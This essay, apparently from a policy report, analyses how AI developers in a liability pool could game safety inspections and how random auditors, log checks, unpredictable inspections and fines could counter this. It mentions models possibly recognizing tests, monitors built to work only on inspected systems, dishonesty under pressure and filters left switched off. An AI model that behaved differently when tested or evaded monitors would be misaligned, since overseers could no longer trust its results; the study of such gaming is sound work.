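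Trout and colleagues propose that insurers without a long record of claims test AI agents and base premiums on the scores and on the safeguards each customer has installed. Some evidence from car insurance suggests that this approach can work. In an American study that Trout cites, drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount became 30% safer. However, a pool of AI developers, unlike a car insurer, could not check its scores against claims.

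The commercial insurance market has so far moved in the direction Schwarcz and Wolff predicted, and may have gone further. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a report in *The Information* that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damages from corporate policies. An insurer that excludes these damages has no reason to find out which of its customers manage the risk well.

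A developers' pool would avoid some of the problems of cyber insurance. It would have a handful of members rather than thousands, so it could inspect each one thoroughly. If the law made membership compulsory, developers could not leave for a less demanding insurer. But the pool would know even less than cyber insurers did about which safeguards prevent the losses it covers, so Schwarcz and Wolff are right that it could not price a developer's care precisely. Precise pricing is unnecessary, though, because a surcharge works if inspectors flag careless firms clearly more often than careful ones and the pool sets the charge high enough.

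Trout's coverage conditions suit facts that an inspector can establish with few mistakes, such as whether a developer monitors all its test runs. If the law required cover, a developer with $6 billion of yearly revenue that went without cover for a month would have to stop selling and would lose about $500 million, more than the surcharge. That is too harsh a penalty for a finding that is wrong about one careful firm in five. For less certain findings, such as whether managers discourage bad news, the pool should use surcharges and let the developer ask for a second inspection by a different team.

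## How a developer could look safer than it is

A developer that faces a $400 million surcharge for failing an inspection can become safer, or it can improve only what inspectors check. The second option is gaming, which means improving an indicator without improving safety to match.

### Rewarding the part that inspectors can measure

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explained how rewarding one part of a job can damage the rest of it. They started from proposals to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, but critics expected them to drill the basic skills in the tests and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. Some teachers would also cheat, like one in Greenville, South Carolina, who was caught in 1989 giving students the answers to statewide tests to earn a better performance rating.

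In the model, an agent divides effort between a task that the principal can measure and one that it cannot. If the principal can measure the first task without error, the best reward for each hour spent on it is:

reward = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ ÷ C₂₂)

B₁ is the value to the principal of one more hour of measured work, and B₂ is the value of one more hour of unmeasured work. The ratio C₁₂ ÷ C₂₂, which comes from the agent's costs of effort, is the number of hours of unmeasured work the agent drops for each extra hour of measured work.

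Suppose a developer's safety team writes test reports, which a liability pool can count, and investigates strange model behavior, which the pool cannot count. An extra hour of report writing prevents $100 of expected damage, and an extra hour of investigation prevents $300. If each hour of report writing displaces 20 minutes of investigation, the $100 gain and $100 loss cancel out, so the pool should pay nothing for reports. If it displaces half an hour, the loss rises to $150, and the pool should charge developers for writing reports. Some work that the pool can count may instead increase investigation. Good records of test runs, for instance, may make investigations easier, and then the pool should reward record-keeping by more than the damage it prevents directly.

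Holmstrom and Milgrom also proved that a flat fee is sometimes best. A homeowner can easily see whether a builder finishes on time, but not how carefully the builder works. If the builder has to divide a single supply of attention between punctuality and care, and a job done without care is worthless, a bonus for finishing on time ruins the job. The homeowner does better to pay a fixed price and rely on the care the builder would take anyway.

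This doesn't mean a pool should charge every developer the same. The flat fee works only because the builder takes some care without being paid for it. A careless developer does little unmeasured safety work, so a surcharge could displace little of it. A surcharge would do harm mainly at careful developers, whose researchers might have to stop investigating something worrying to finish a report for the inspector. A developer can also hire more people, so an extra hour of measured work need not take an hour away from unmeasured work.

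An agent may also spend money manipulating the measure itself, like the teacher in Greenville. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that the principal should then set the reward by weighing this waste against the genuine work the reward produces. If a pool's inspections are noisy, it needs a larger surcharge to make care worthwhile, but a larger surcharge also makes faking more profitable.

### What a fake pass is worth

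In the running example, becoming careful costs a developer $290 million a year and reduces its own expected losses by $90 million. The $400 million surcharge is just large enough to make being careful worthwhile when careless developers are flagged 70% of the time and careful ones 20%.

Now suppose a careless developer can spend $50 million a year on window dressing, such as polished documents, rehearsed interviews and a monitor that works well only on the systems inspectors usually test. The spending cuts its chance of being flagged from 70% to 25% but leaves its chance of a catastrophe at 1%.

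| What the developer does | Yearly spending | Chance of a flag | Total yearly cost, $400 million surcharge | Total yearly cost, $3 billion surcharge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neglects safety | $0 | 70% | $280 million | $2.1 billion |
| Neglects safety and fakes | $50 million | 25% | $150 million | $800 million |
| Takes care | $290 million | 20% | $280 million | $800 million |

The totals for the careful developer are net of the $90 million it saves. With the original surcharge, faking costs $150 million and honest care costs $280 million, so the developer will fake. Honest care becomes cheaper only when the surcharge exceeds $3 billion, which is 30% of everything the developer can pay. A careful developer would then owe an average of $600 million a year in mistaken surcharges, before any rebate.

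Faking also makes inspections much less informative. Without faking, three independent clean inspections raise an observer's confidence that a developer is careful from 50% to 95%. If half of careless developers fake, the same results raise it only to about 70%, and if all of them fake, to about 55%.

A careful developer might also buy window dressing, so buying it doesn't prove that a developer is careless. If spending $50 million on it cut a careful developer's chance of being flagged from 20% to 5%, the developer would save $60 million on average in mistaken surcharges.

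The $50 million and 25% figures are invented. With the original surcharge, a careless developer would gain from lowering its flag rate to 25% if doing so cost less than $180 million. The practical question is therefore how much it costs to fake each kind of indicator, and developers' conduct since 2023 gives some idea.

### Counting capability as safety

The easiest way for a developer to look safe is to relabel something it was going to do anyway. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) uses its title to mean presenting improvements in a model's general capability as progress on safety. The paper examines which safety benchmarks, or standard tests, allow this.

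Ren and colleagues first tested 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of mathematics, medical knowledge, reasoning and other capabilities. They used a statistical method called principal component analysis to combine each model's results into a single capability score, chosen to best capture the differences between models. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then checked whether models with higher capability scores also ranked higher on each safety benchmark. The table shows some of the correlations, with the safety benchmarks scored so that higher always means safer.

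| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long texts, used in research on supervising AI | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer in conversation | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
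| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful and power-seeking choices in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the answer the user prefers | −0.67 |

For comparison, scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college admission tests, correlate at about 0.82. A developer could therefore expect to improve on the first four benchmarks just by training a larger model. More capable models did worse on the last two.

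Ren and colleagues give an example involving BBQ, a test of social bias. One set of its questions lacks the information needed to answer them, and a comparison set includes it. Google DeepMind reported scores on the comparison set as a safety measure, although they mostly reflect how well a model reads and have a correlation of 0.77 with capability. Ren and colleagues call this a mistake rather than a deception, but an outsider could not easily tell which it was.

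A safety benchmark may correlate with capability because more capable models really are safer in some ways. They make fewer careless errors, although they can also do more damage in the wrong hands. A low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good, only that training a larger model is unlikely to be enough to raise the score.

These results are dated because the models in the study, such as Llama-3 70B, are far behind current ones. MASK, a benchmark released by Ren and others in 2025, separates honesty from accuracy by testing whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. In its tests, more capable models were more accurate but not more honest. By August 2026, Anthropic's clearest capability tests had stopped registering improvements because its models already scored so high, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters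 off* (2026).

Developers now rely more on written arguments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its case about misalignment on eight main claims, including that its models probably cannot do much covertly and that Anthropic would probably limit the harm from most kinds of misbehavior. A developer can't strengthen such an argument just by training a larger model, but an argument is harder to score than a benchmark, and a company can choose which evidence to include. The report also acknowledges that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes, in which case good test results would be weaker evidence than they seem.

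### Promising resources that nobody can check

In 2023, OpenAI pledged to give 20% of its computing power to a new safety team called Superalignment. The company got credit for the pledge immediately, but outsiders had no way to check whether it followed through.

The team's co-leader, Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024 and wrote on X that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI then disbanded the team. *Fortune* reported that it had received far less than its promised share of computing power. OpenAI told reporters that it was moving the team's members into its other research groups, and Sam Altman replied to Leike that the company had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it. Neither response included a figure for computing power.

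OpenAI may well have meant the pledge and then found that it needed the chips for its products. The wording also left room for disagreement. The pledge covered 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, which it planned to spend over four years. If its total supply grew tenfold in that time, it could keep the promise while giving the team only 2% of the later total. It could also have argued in May 2024 that it still had three years to deliver.

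An inspector with access to computing logs could have settled the matter quickly by adding up the team's usage. Without that access, a promise of resources is among the easiest indicators to fake, because a developer can make one without spending anything and is unlikely to face a clear deadline for delivering the resources.

### Moving a threshold as a model approaches it

A developer whose model is about to reach a threshold in its safety framework can strengthen its safeguards, delay the model or rewrite the threshold, and rewriting it is usually the easiest option.

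Between its risk reports of February and August 2026, Anthropic rewrote two of its thresholds, one for AI that automates research and development and one for novel chemical and biological weapons. The weapons threshold had covered AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make them, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. According to The Next Web, the August report concluded that Anthropic's models may give significant uplift to relevant threat actors but do not meet the new threshold. The same models might have met the old threshold.

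Anthropic disclosed the changes in the introduction to its report, under a heading about what had changed since the last one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, described the new definitions as more specific than the old ones, which is a reasonable aim. Mowshowitz found the research threshold harder to understand but acceptable, and was more concerned about the weapons threshold, because a model might help someone build a weapon without replacing an expert.

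There are good reasons to let developers revise their frameworks. If companies could never relax a rule, they would write weak rules from the start, as Mowshowitz acknowledges. Regulation can also require revisions. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to define at least one level of risk that their model has not reached, according to METR. A company whose model reaches the highest level therefore has to define a new level.

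Mowshowitz still thinks that companies should need much stronger evidence before they relax a rule that is about to apply to them, and should sometimes follow a rule even when it seems silly. But Mowshowitz now expects developers to change or ignore a threshold if crossing it looks harmless, and to treat an obviously dangerous model as if it had crossed one. If that is right, the text of a framework is weak evidence of when a developer will act and when it won't, and a pool would have to judge the people who interpret the framework.

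An inspector could partly separate gaming from honest revision by comparing the date the new wording was first drafted with the dates of the test results. A developer that changed the threshold before it knew how its new model would score had less opportunity to game it. The inspector could also check the new model against the old threshold. If the model crosses it, the developer should have to explain what it has learned since writing that threshold that justifies treating the danger as smaller.

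Anthropic may not have gained much time from the reworded threshold for research. Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal reading, as concluding in November that Anthropic already appeared to have crossed it.

### Testing briefly or late

A developer can complete every test in its framework and still learn little if testers have too little time. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to assess its newest models, whereas some testers of GPT-4 had had six months. One of GPT-4's testers told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them.

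That explanation is plausible, and whether it is true makes a large difference. Suppose testers have a 5% chance each day of discovering a particular dangerous capability. They have a 95% chance of finding it in 60 days but only a 23% chance in five. If automation allows them to do ten days' work in one, their chance of finding it in five days rises to 92%. If automation speeds up only the routine tests, and a person has to notice the dangerous capability, the chance stays close to 23%. A pool would therefore need to know what the testers did with their time as well as how long they had.

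A developer can also start using a model before testing it. Most frameworks focus on the release of a model to customers, although METR found that some also call for tests during training. A company may use a model internally and never release it.

In its August report, Anthropic revealed an internal system called Model 2, which is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, the company's best model at the time. Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company did not plan to release it. Model 2 had not gone through all the tests Anthropic runs before a release.

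This is not good evidence of gaming, because Anthropic chose to reveal the model, covered it in its assessment of misalignment, and has a separate review process for models it uses internally. But the case shows how a developer could have a perfect record of testing before release while testing its most capable model less than the ones it sells. A pool that measured only the share of released models that had passed every test would give each member a reason to keep its riskiest models inside the company.

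### Disclosing selectively

Readers of the public version of Anthropic's August report learned only that AI had sped up the company's research by less than a factor of two. METR, which also saw the confidential version, knew that Anthropic thought the true factor could plausibly be higher.

The public statement was not false, since Anthropic's best estimate was just under two. But the public could not see how close the estimate was to two, or how uncertain Anthropic was about it. Anthropic's reason for redacting METR's later assessment was that the details could help other developers move faster. That reason doesn't apply very well here, because a competitor would learn little from the words "it may be more than two".

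In METR's main analysis of benchmark scores, Anthropic's models had been improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025. Other reasonable assumptions about task difficulty gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that its best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, according to Brinsa. METR gave these polls little weight because researchers can work much faster without the company's models improving any faster. Still, a developer could publish the 1.1 to appear cautious or the 12 to impress investors, without inventing either figure.

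Less than three months after Anthropic's report, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) said that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Some of the change from "less than two" to "about twice" may be real, because Anthropic's report covered the period to July 15, while METR's assessment continued until late October.

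Anthropic also had one of its own models, Mythos 5, check for selective disclosure. It gave the model access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft section on misalignment misrepresented or left out anything the company knew. After 24 minutes, the model judged the draft candid and largely faithful, but found one part "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also objected that Anthropic had completely redacted one of the incidents most informative about its models' alignment. Anthropic published these criticisms and called them fair, but did not revise the report to address them fully. A review by the company's own product can't replace an outside inspector, as the model itself pointed out, but this one let outsiders know that there was an incident worth asking about.

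### When a company corrects itself

The same report contains a good example of honest revision. Anthropic uses filters called classifiers to stop its models from helping people build biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, these filters did not run on the platforms where contractors rated the models' answers. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the filters and the logs that would have revealed the problem.

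Anthropic then had a model search the exchanges for harmful biological content. It flagged 1,197 transcripts, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the other 62, plus 30 randomly chosen deliberate tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk. But after discovering it, the company thought it more likely that it had other undiscovered problems of this kind.

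For eleven months, Anthropic had looked safer than it was, apparently without trying to. If an inspector had asked whether it had deployed the filters, the truthful answer would have been yes. To discover the gap, the inspector would have had to ask which traffic bypassed the filters, or send a harmful request through a contractor's account.

In August the company corrected its February rating of the risk from its models from very low to low. It also raised its current rating for misalignment risk from very low to low because of recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. It thought its own arguments probably still supported a rating of very low, and senior people at the company disagreed about the decision.

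Both corrections made Anthropic look worse, so they are hard to explain as gaming. A company that revises its standards and ratings honestly should sometimes do so in ways that make it look worse, whereas one that games them will revise them only in its favor. A pool could therefore keep a list of every revision and its direction. A developer could still manipulate this test by admitting minor problems to gain trust while hiding a serious one. Mowshowitz was impressed by how much Anthropic had disclosed, but only on the assumption that it had not left out the worst.

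### Whether developers kept their commitments

These cases come mostly from OpenAI and Anthropic, which disclose more than most developers and attract more reporting. Studies that check many companies against the same list of promises give a broader picture.

The most detailed assessment is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). It scored 16 companies on eight commitments they had made to the US government in 2023, using only their public disclosures. OpenAI had the highest score, 83%, while the average was just over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, where they averaged 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

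A company that scored zero in this study disclosed nothing that counted, but it may still have acted. Companies have good reason to keep quiet about security, since a detailed description of their defenses would help thieves. A low score can therefore reflect broken promises, secrecy, or both. A developer could also raise its score just by publishing more about what it already does.

More recent evidence concerns a promise that is much easier to check. In May 2024, 16 companies agreed at a summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined them later. By December 2025, 12 companies had published one, according to METR. That left eight of the 20 without a framework ten months after the deadline most of them had accepted, and they apparently faced few consequences.

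Neither result shows whether the companies that published a framework followed it. A liability pool would need to know this above all, but outsiders can rarely determine it from public documents.

### How easy gaming is

The table gives rough ratings for the main kinds of indicator. The last column assumes that a pool already charges members according to their results, which gives members a reason to fake those results.

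| Indicator | Cost of faking | Chance of detection | Strength of a good result as evidence of care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety benchmark scores | Very low if they rise with capability | High, because outsiders can compare them with capability scores | Weak |
| Promised or reported resources | Very low: the developer can relabel work or miss its target | Low from outside, high with payrolls and computing logs | Weak, unless an auditor checks the logs |
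| Published safety framework | Low: the developer can write vague rules or change them | High for changed wording, low for broken rules | Weak |
| Completed tests and sign-offs | Low: the developer can shorten the tests | Moderate, if records show how long they took and what they covered | Weak to moderate |
| The developer's own risk report | Low: it can omit inconvenient evidence | Low, unless the inspector also sees the confidential version | Weak, though admissions are stronger |
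| Staff surveys and interviews | Moderate: managers have to influence many people | Moderate, because some employees will object | Moderate |
| Speed of response to alarms | Moderate: the developer has to ignore alarms or alter records | Moderate, higher if outsiders have their own records | Moderate |
| Safeguards that outsiders test | High if the tests cover all of the developer's systems | High | Strong |

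Developers can easily game a pool that relies on what they publish about themselves. With the original $400 million surcharge, a careless developer could profitably spend up to $180 million a year on faking its inspection results, and most of the methods in the top half of the table would cost far less. Some would cost nothing, since the developer was going to train a larger model or publish a report anyway.

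A safeguard that outsiders can test is much harder to fake. If a developer's monitor has to catch staged attacks on every system the developer runs, building a good monitor may be the easiest way to pass. But if inspectors always test the same system, the developer can pass with a good monitor on that system alone.

None of these cases proves that a developer meant to deceive anyone, and every company had an explanation that could be true. But the companies had mainly their reputations at stake. Developers that stood to lose $400 million would have a much stronger reason to game their indicators, so a pool should expect more gaming than the record so far suggests.

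## Making indicators harder to game

A pool can discourage faking by making it harder or more likely to be discovered. The easiest place to start is the choice of inspector, because a developer that can choose a lenient one doesn't need to fake anything.

### Who picks and pays the inspector

The best evidence comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. Auditors charged about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so many auditors presumably skipped measurements.

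Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system at 473 plants, working with the state's pollution regulator. They chose about half of the plants at random and made four changes there over two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
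- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in their smoke, but the engineers found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

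Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit, and the new system cut this by about 80%. If all the errors favored the plants, the share of over-limit readings that auditors passed fell from about two-thirds to about one-seventh. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once were more honest under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from recruiting better firms.

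Plants in the new system also polluted less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues' explanation is that the regulator mostly saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for extreme violations. Honest reports seem to have changed a plant's behavior only when a bad report could bring a harsh penalty, so a liability pool would need its surcharge as well as honest inspectors.

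The new system cost about $1,300 per plant, including plants' cleanup spending, and Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated the benefits at $7,300. Gujarat made random assignment compulsory in 2015, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Reported pollution did jump when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. But an accuracy bonus only works for things that two teams can measure in the same way. Two teams that sample the same chimney should get similar results, and so should two teams that stage the same attacks on a developer's monitor. Inspectors judging whether managers discourage bad news may honestly disagree, so a pool should not pay them for agreeing.

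In 2026, a similar argument began over who should choose AI developers' inspectors. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July, would require the largest developers to hire licensed "independent verification organizations". According to the legislation tracker BillTrack50, the bill would also override state laws that impose new auditing duties on developers, which could affect the audits that Illinois plans to require from 2028.

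Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, objects that under this bill and similar proposals, developers would typically select and pay their verifiers. Verifiers would then compete to be lenient, as credit-rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis. Supporters reply that the government could revoke the license of a verifier that passed every developer. Weil doubts the government could do this well, since the main reason for using private verifiers is that it lacks the expertise to judge developers itself.

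Gujarat's experience supports Weil. The state could already revoke dishonest auditors' certification, and it barred all auditors from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, yet false reports were routine. Some supporters of private verification share part of this concern. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* compares three proposals and calls OpenAI's the weakest at separating developers from their testers, because each developer would hire its own auditor.

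Weil would give the job to insurers, who lose money if they underestimate a risk. This works for losses that an insurer can pay. Weil acknowledges that for the largest catastrophes an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor, so the law should also require insurers to disclose their risk assessments and make them liable for false ones. A pool that covers catastrophes has the same problem, so it should not assume that having its own money at stake will keep its inspectors honest.

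The Gujarat system would be easier to copy. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that an independent nonprofit run a fund that would choose and pay the assessors. Each leading developer might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million. That should easily cover the audits, since Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that one at their second level of assurance, AAL-2, might cost $1 million or more, and continuous auditing at the higher levels several million dollars a year.

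Inspectors who take no money from a developer can still depend on it for access, as METR does. The pool's contract should therefore guarantee the same access to whichever team the pool sends. If a member refuses a request without a good reason, the inspectors should assume the worst about what they were not allowed to see. Brundage and colleagues point out that financial auditors already have standards for this situation.

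Random assignment is also harder when there are few inspectors. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that specialized organizations and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time staff evaluating the safety of frontier AI. Frequent rotation would take up some of their time, because each new team has to learn how the developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where this learning takes a long time. Each team in a pool could stay with one developer for two or three years, while a different team repeats part of its work.

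### Surprise visits

Even an honest inspector can be misled if the developer knows when to expect a visit. In Gujarat, auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could run its pollution controls properly for just that day. American hospitals get less warning because inspectors from the Joint Commission, a nonprofit that accredits them, arrive unannounced. But according to Fox News, many hospitals quickly alert their staff once inspectors appear, and hold training sessions.

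To test whether patients fared better during these visits, Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017) compared Medicare patients admitted to 1,984 hospitals in inspection weeks with those admitted in the three weeks before and after. Healthcare Dive reports that 7.03% of patients admitted in inspection weeks died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% in the other weeks. After adjustment for differences between patients, the gap was 0.12 percentage points, or about one death per 830 admissions. The true gap could plausibly have been as small as 0.01 points or as large as 0.22.

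The effect was larger at major teaching hospitals, where the death rate fell from 6.41% to 5.93%. The researchers estimated that keeping up the same vigilance all year at large teaching hospitals could prevent 3,600 deaths.

The researchers could not tell what the staff did differently. Rates of a common hospital infection and several other measures of safety did not change significantly. In Harvard Medical School's account of the study, Barnett compares the effect to drivers slowing down when they see a police officer.

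If that comparison is right, these hospitals could already provide slightly better care but did so only while inspectors were watching, so the inspectors saw better care than usual. More than 98% of hospitals passed, so the inspections also did little to distinguish between them.

A surprise visit keeps people from preparing beforehand, but they can still react quickly on the day. An AI inspector can partly avoid this problem by examining days that have already passed. Suppose a developer switches off its monitor on one day in ten to speed up its tests. If the developer leaves the monitor on during the week an inspector is watching, the inspector will find nothing. But checking the logs for 30 randomly chosen days from the past year would give the inspector a 96% chance of finding at least one day when the monitor was off.

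This requires complete logs that the developer's staff can't edit. Anthropic's contractor platforms had neither filters nor logs, so an inspector should treat a missing log as a failed check. Storing a year of logs costs money and creates another target for thieves. The logs could stay on the developer's premises while an outside body keeps a digital fingerprint of each day's file, which would show whether anyone had changed it.

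### Keeping developers unsure what will count

A developer that knows exactly which indicators will affect its charge can neglect everything else. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, analyze when it helps to leave people uncertain about how they will be rewarded. Jeremy Bentham argued as early as 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study the whole syllabus if they did not know which part the examiners would test. More recently, some American law schools that knew the formula behind the *U.S. News* rankings cut their number of full-time students to raise their median test score.

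In the model, an agent divides effort between two tasks. One is λ times as costly for the agent as the other, but only the agent knows which. The principal needs both done. If the principal announces the same reward for both tasks, the agent does only the easier one. Ederer and colleagues prove that no menu of simple contracts with known rewards can get both kinds of agent to work on both tasks.

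The principal can instead announce that a coin toss will decide which task earns more. An agent who dislikes risk will then work on both, as insurance against the coin landing the wrong way. In the simplest case, only the task that wins the toss earns anything. If the agent works on both tasks, the difference in effort between them is:

gap = ln(λ) ÷ (r × β)

Here r is how strongly the agent dislikes risk, and β is the reward per unit of measured performance. The gap shrinks as either increases, and disappears when the tasks are equally burdensome for the agent (λ = 1).

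The uncertainty has a price, because an agent who dislikes risk wants more pay for bearing it. Ederer and colleagues show that an openly announced scheme is better for the principal in any of these cases:

- The principal knows which task the agent finds easier.
- The agent doesn't dislike risk enough to work on both tasks.
- The principal's need for balance is no stronger than the agent's preference for the easier task.

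Two of the conditions for secrecy probably hold for AI developers. A developer knows better than the pool which of its safeguards it can improve most easily, and a good monitor does not make up for a test environment that agents can easily escape. The condition on risk is more doubtful, because a developer may not mind an uncertain surcharge.

But uncertainty can deter faking even by a developer that doesn't mind risk, because the developer has to fake more things. Suppose that in the running example, the $50 million of window dressing covers only one of five areas, and inspectors examine one area a year.

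| What the careless developer fakes | Yearly spending | Chance of a flag | Total yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | 70% | $280 million |
| The one area it knows inspectors will examine | $50 million | 25% | $150 million |
| One area, when inspectors choose at random | $50 million | 61% | $294 million |
| All five areas | $250 million | 25% | $350 million |

If the inspectors choose at random, faking costs more than doing nothing, and the original $400 million surcharge is again just enough to make care worthwhile. This holds only if each area has to be faked separately. If one team could polish the documents and rehearse the staff in all five areas for less than $180 million, faking all of them would still pay.

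A pool needs to hide very little, so developers can still learn what inspectors want and improve. In the model, the agent knows both possible reward schemes but not the result of the coin toss. A pool could similarly publish every standard and the full list of areas, and keep secret only which areas and systems it will examine this year. After the inspection, it should show the developer the evidence behind any flag so they can fix the problem.

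Test questions may have to stay secret for longer, because a developer could train its model to pass them. Brundage and colleagues suggest that companies promise not to view, keep or train on an auditor's test material without permission. Auditors could also plant distinctive text in the material to help detect whether a later model was trained on it.

### Looking behind the summary

The next remedy is to examine evidence that is hard to fake. A polished summary is easy to write, but inventing a year of consistent alarms, messages and computing records is much harder. If a report says that staff investigated every alarm, an inspector should pick 20 alarms at random and trace each one through the original records. If staff had ignored a fifth of all alarms, this sample would have a 99% chance of including at least one ignored alarm.

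Brundage and colleagues recommend several checks for the highest levels of assurance, including comparing a company's public documents with its private ones. They also suggest accounting for all of a company's computing power, since heavy unexplained use might reveal a model the company has not shown to auditors. This accounting is technically difficult, so for now a pool would have to take some claims about computing power on trust.

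Confidential interviews make it riskier to fake an indicator because any employee who knows could reveal it. If 30 employees know that a monitor covers only the systems inspectors usually test, and each has a 5% chance of revealing this in an interview, the inspectors have a 79% chance of finding out. If fear of retaliation reduces each employee's chance to 1%, the inspectors' chance falls to 26%. The real figures would depend on how many people knew and whether they influenced one another. Brundage and colleagues also propose protected channels and bounties for whistleblowers. A bounty might encourage false accusations, so it should be paid only after other evidence has confirmed the claim.

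As in Gujarat, a second team should repeat a random sample of inspections. If the pool inspects five members twice a year, rechecking 20% of the inspections means two more a year. At about $1 million each, the repeat inspections would cost far less than a $400 million surcharge. The second team should not see the first team's results until it has finished, or it may just agree with them.

### Fines for false statements

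Discovery deters faking only if it costs the developer something. Under the original scheme, faking costs a careless developer $150 million a year and honest care costs $280 million. Faking therefore has to become at least $130 million more expensive. If the pool fines a developer for deceiving inspectors, on top of any surcharge, the rule is:

minimum fine = $130 million ÷ chance of catching the faker

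| Chance of catching the faker | Total yearly cost of faking with a $1 billion fine | Minimum fine to make care as cheap as faking |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $160 million | $13 billion |
| 5% | $200 million | $2.6 billion |
| 13% | $280 million | $1 billion |
| 20% | $350 million | $650 million |
| 50% | $650 million | $260 million |

The pool could reach the 13% rate by rechecking a fifth of its inspections with a team that detects window dressing 65% of the time. A $1 billion fine would then be just enough. At a 1% rate, the fine would have to be $13 billion, but the developer can pay only $10 billion. Severe penalties can't make up for very weak inspections, because a developer can be judgment-proof against fines as well as damages.

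The fine also has to be larger than the charge for a poor result. Suppose a developer has failed an internal test and would owe $400 million if it told the inspector. If hiding the result carries a 50% chance of being caught, the developer will tell the truth only if being caught would cost it more than $800 million in total. If the chance is only 20%, the total has to be more than $2 billion.

Large fines make mistakes by the pool more expensive too. An honest developer with a 2% yearly chance of wrongly receiving a $1 billion fine would lose $20 million a year on average. The pool should therefore demand much stronger evidence for a fine than for a surcharge, and let someone independent of both sides hear appeals. Spending more on detection would probably work better than increasing the fine.

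### Keeping developers candid

Heavy penalties can encourage firms to withhold reports. In Gujarat, about 30% of the plants in the experiment submitted no audit report in a given year. Some had closed or claimed that the rules did not cover them, but Duflo and colleagues found signs that especially dirty plants under the old system were avoiding audits, and argued that the regulator's penalties encouraged this. The state could legally close a plant for not submitting a report, but this evidently did not deter every plant. A pool should make refusing an inspection cost at least as much as the worst possible finding, and should actually collect the charge.

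The problem is harder with near misses, which firms already have reasons to underreport. Weil argues that courts should award punitive damages after a near miss, set so that the developer pays for the catastrophe it risked. In the running example, a catastrophe would cause $40 billion more damage than the developer could pay for. If near misses are 50 times as common as catastrophes, charging $800 million for each near miss would cover that shortfall on average. The advantage over waiting for a catastrophe is that the developer can still pay. But a developer that owed $800 million for each near miss it admitted would be strongly tempted to classify near misses as something else.

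The pool could charge much more for a near miss that it discovers than for one that a member reports. If a member has an even chance of keeping a near miss secret, the charge for a discovered one must be more than twice the charge for a reported one, or reporting won't cost less on average than hiding. The pool might also keep the charge for reported near misses low until it knows how many it can discover on its own.

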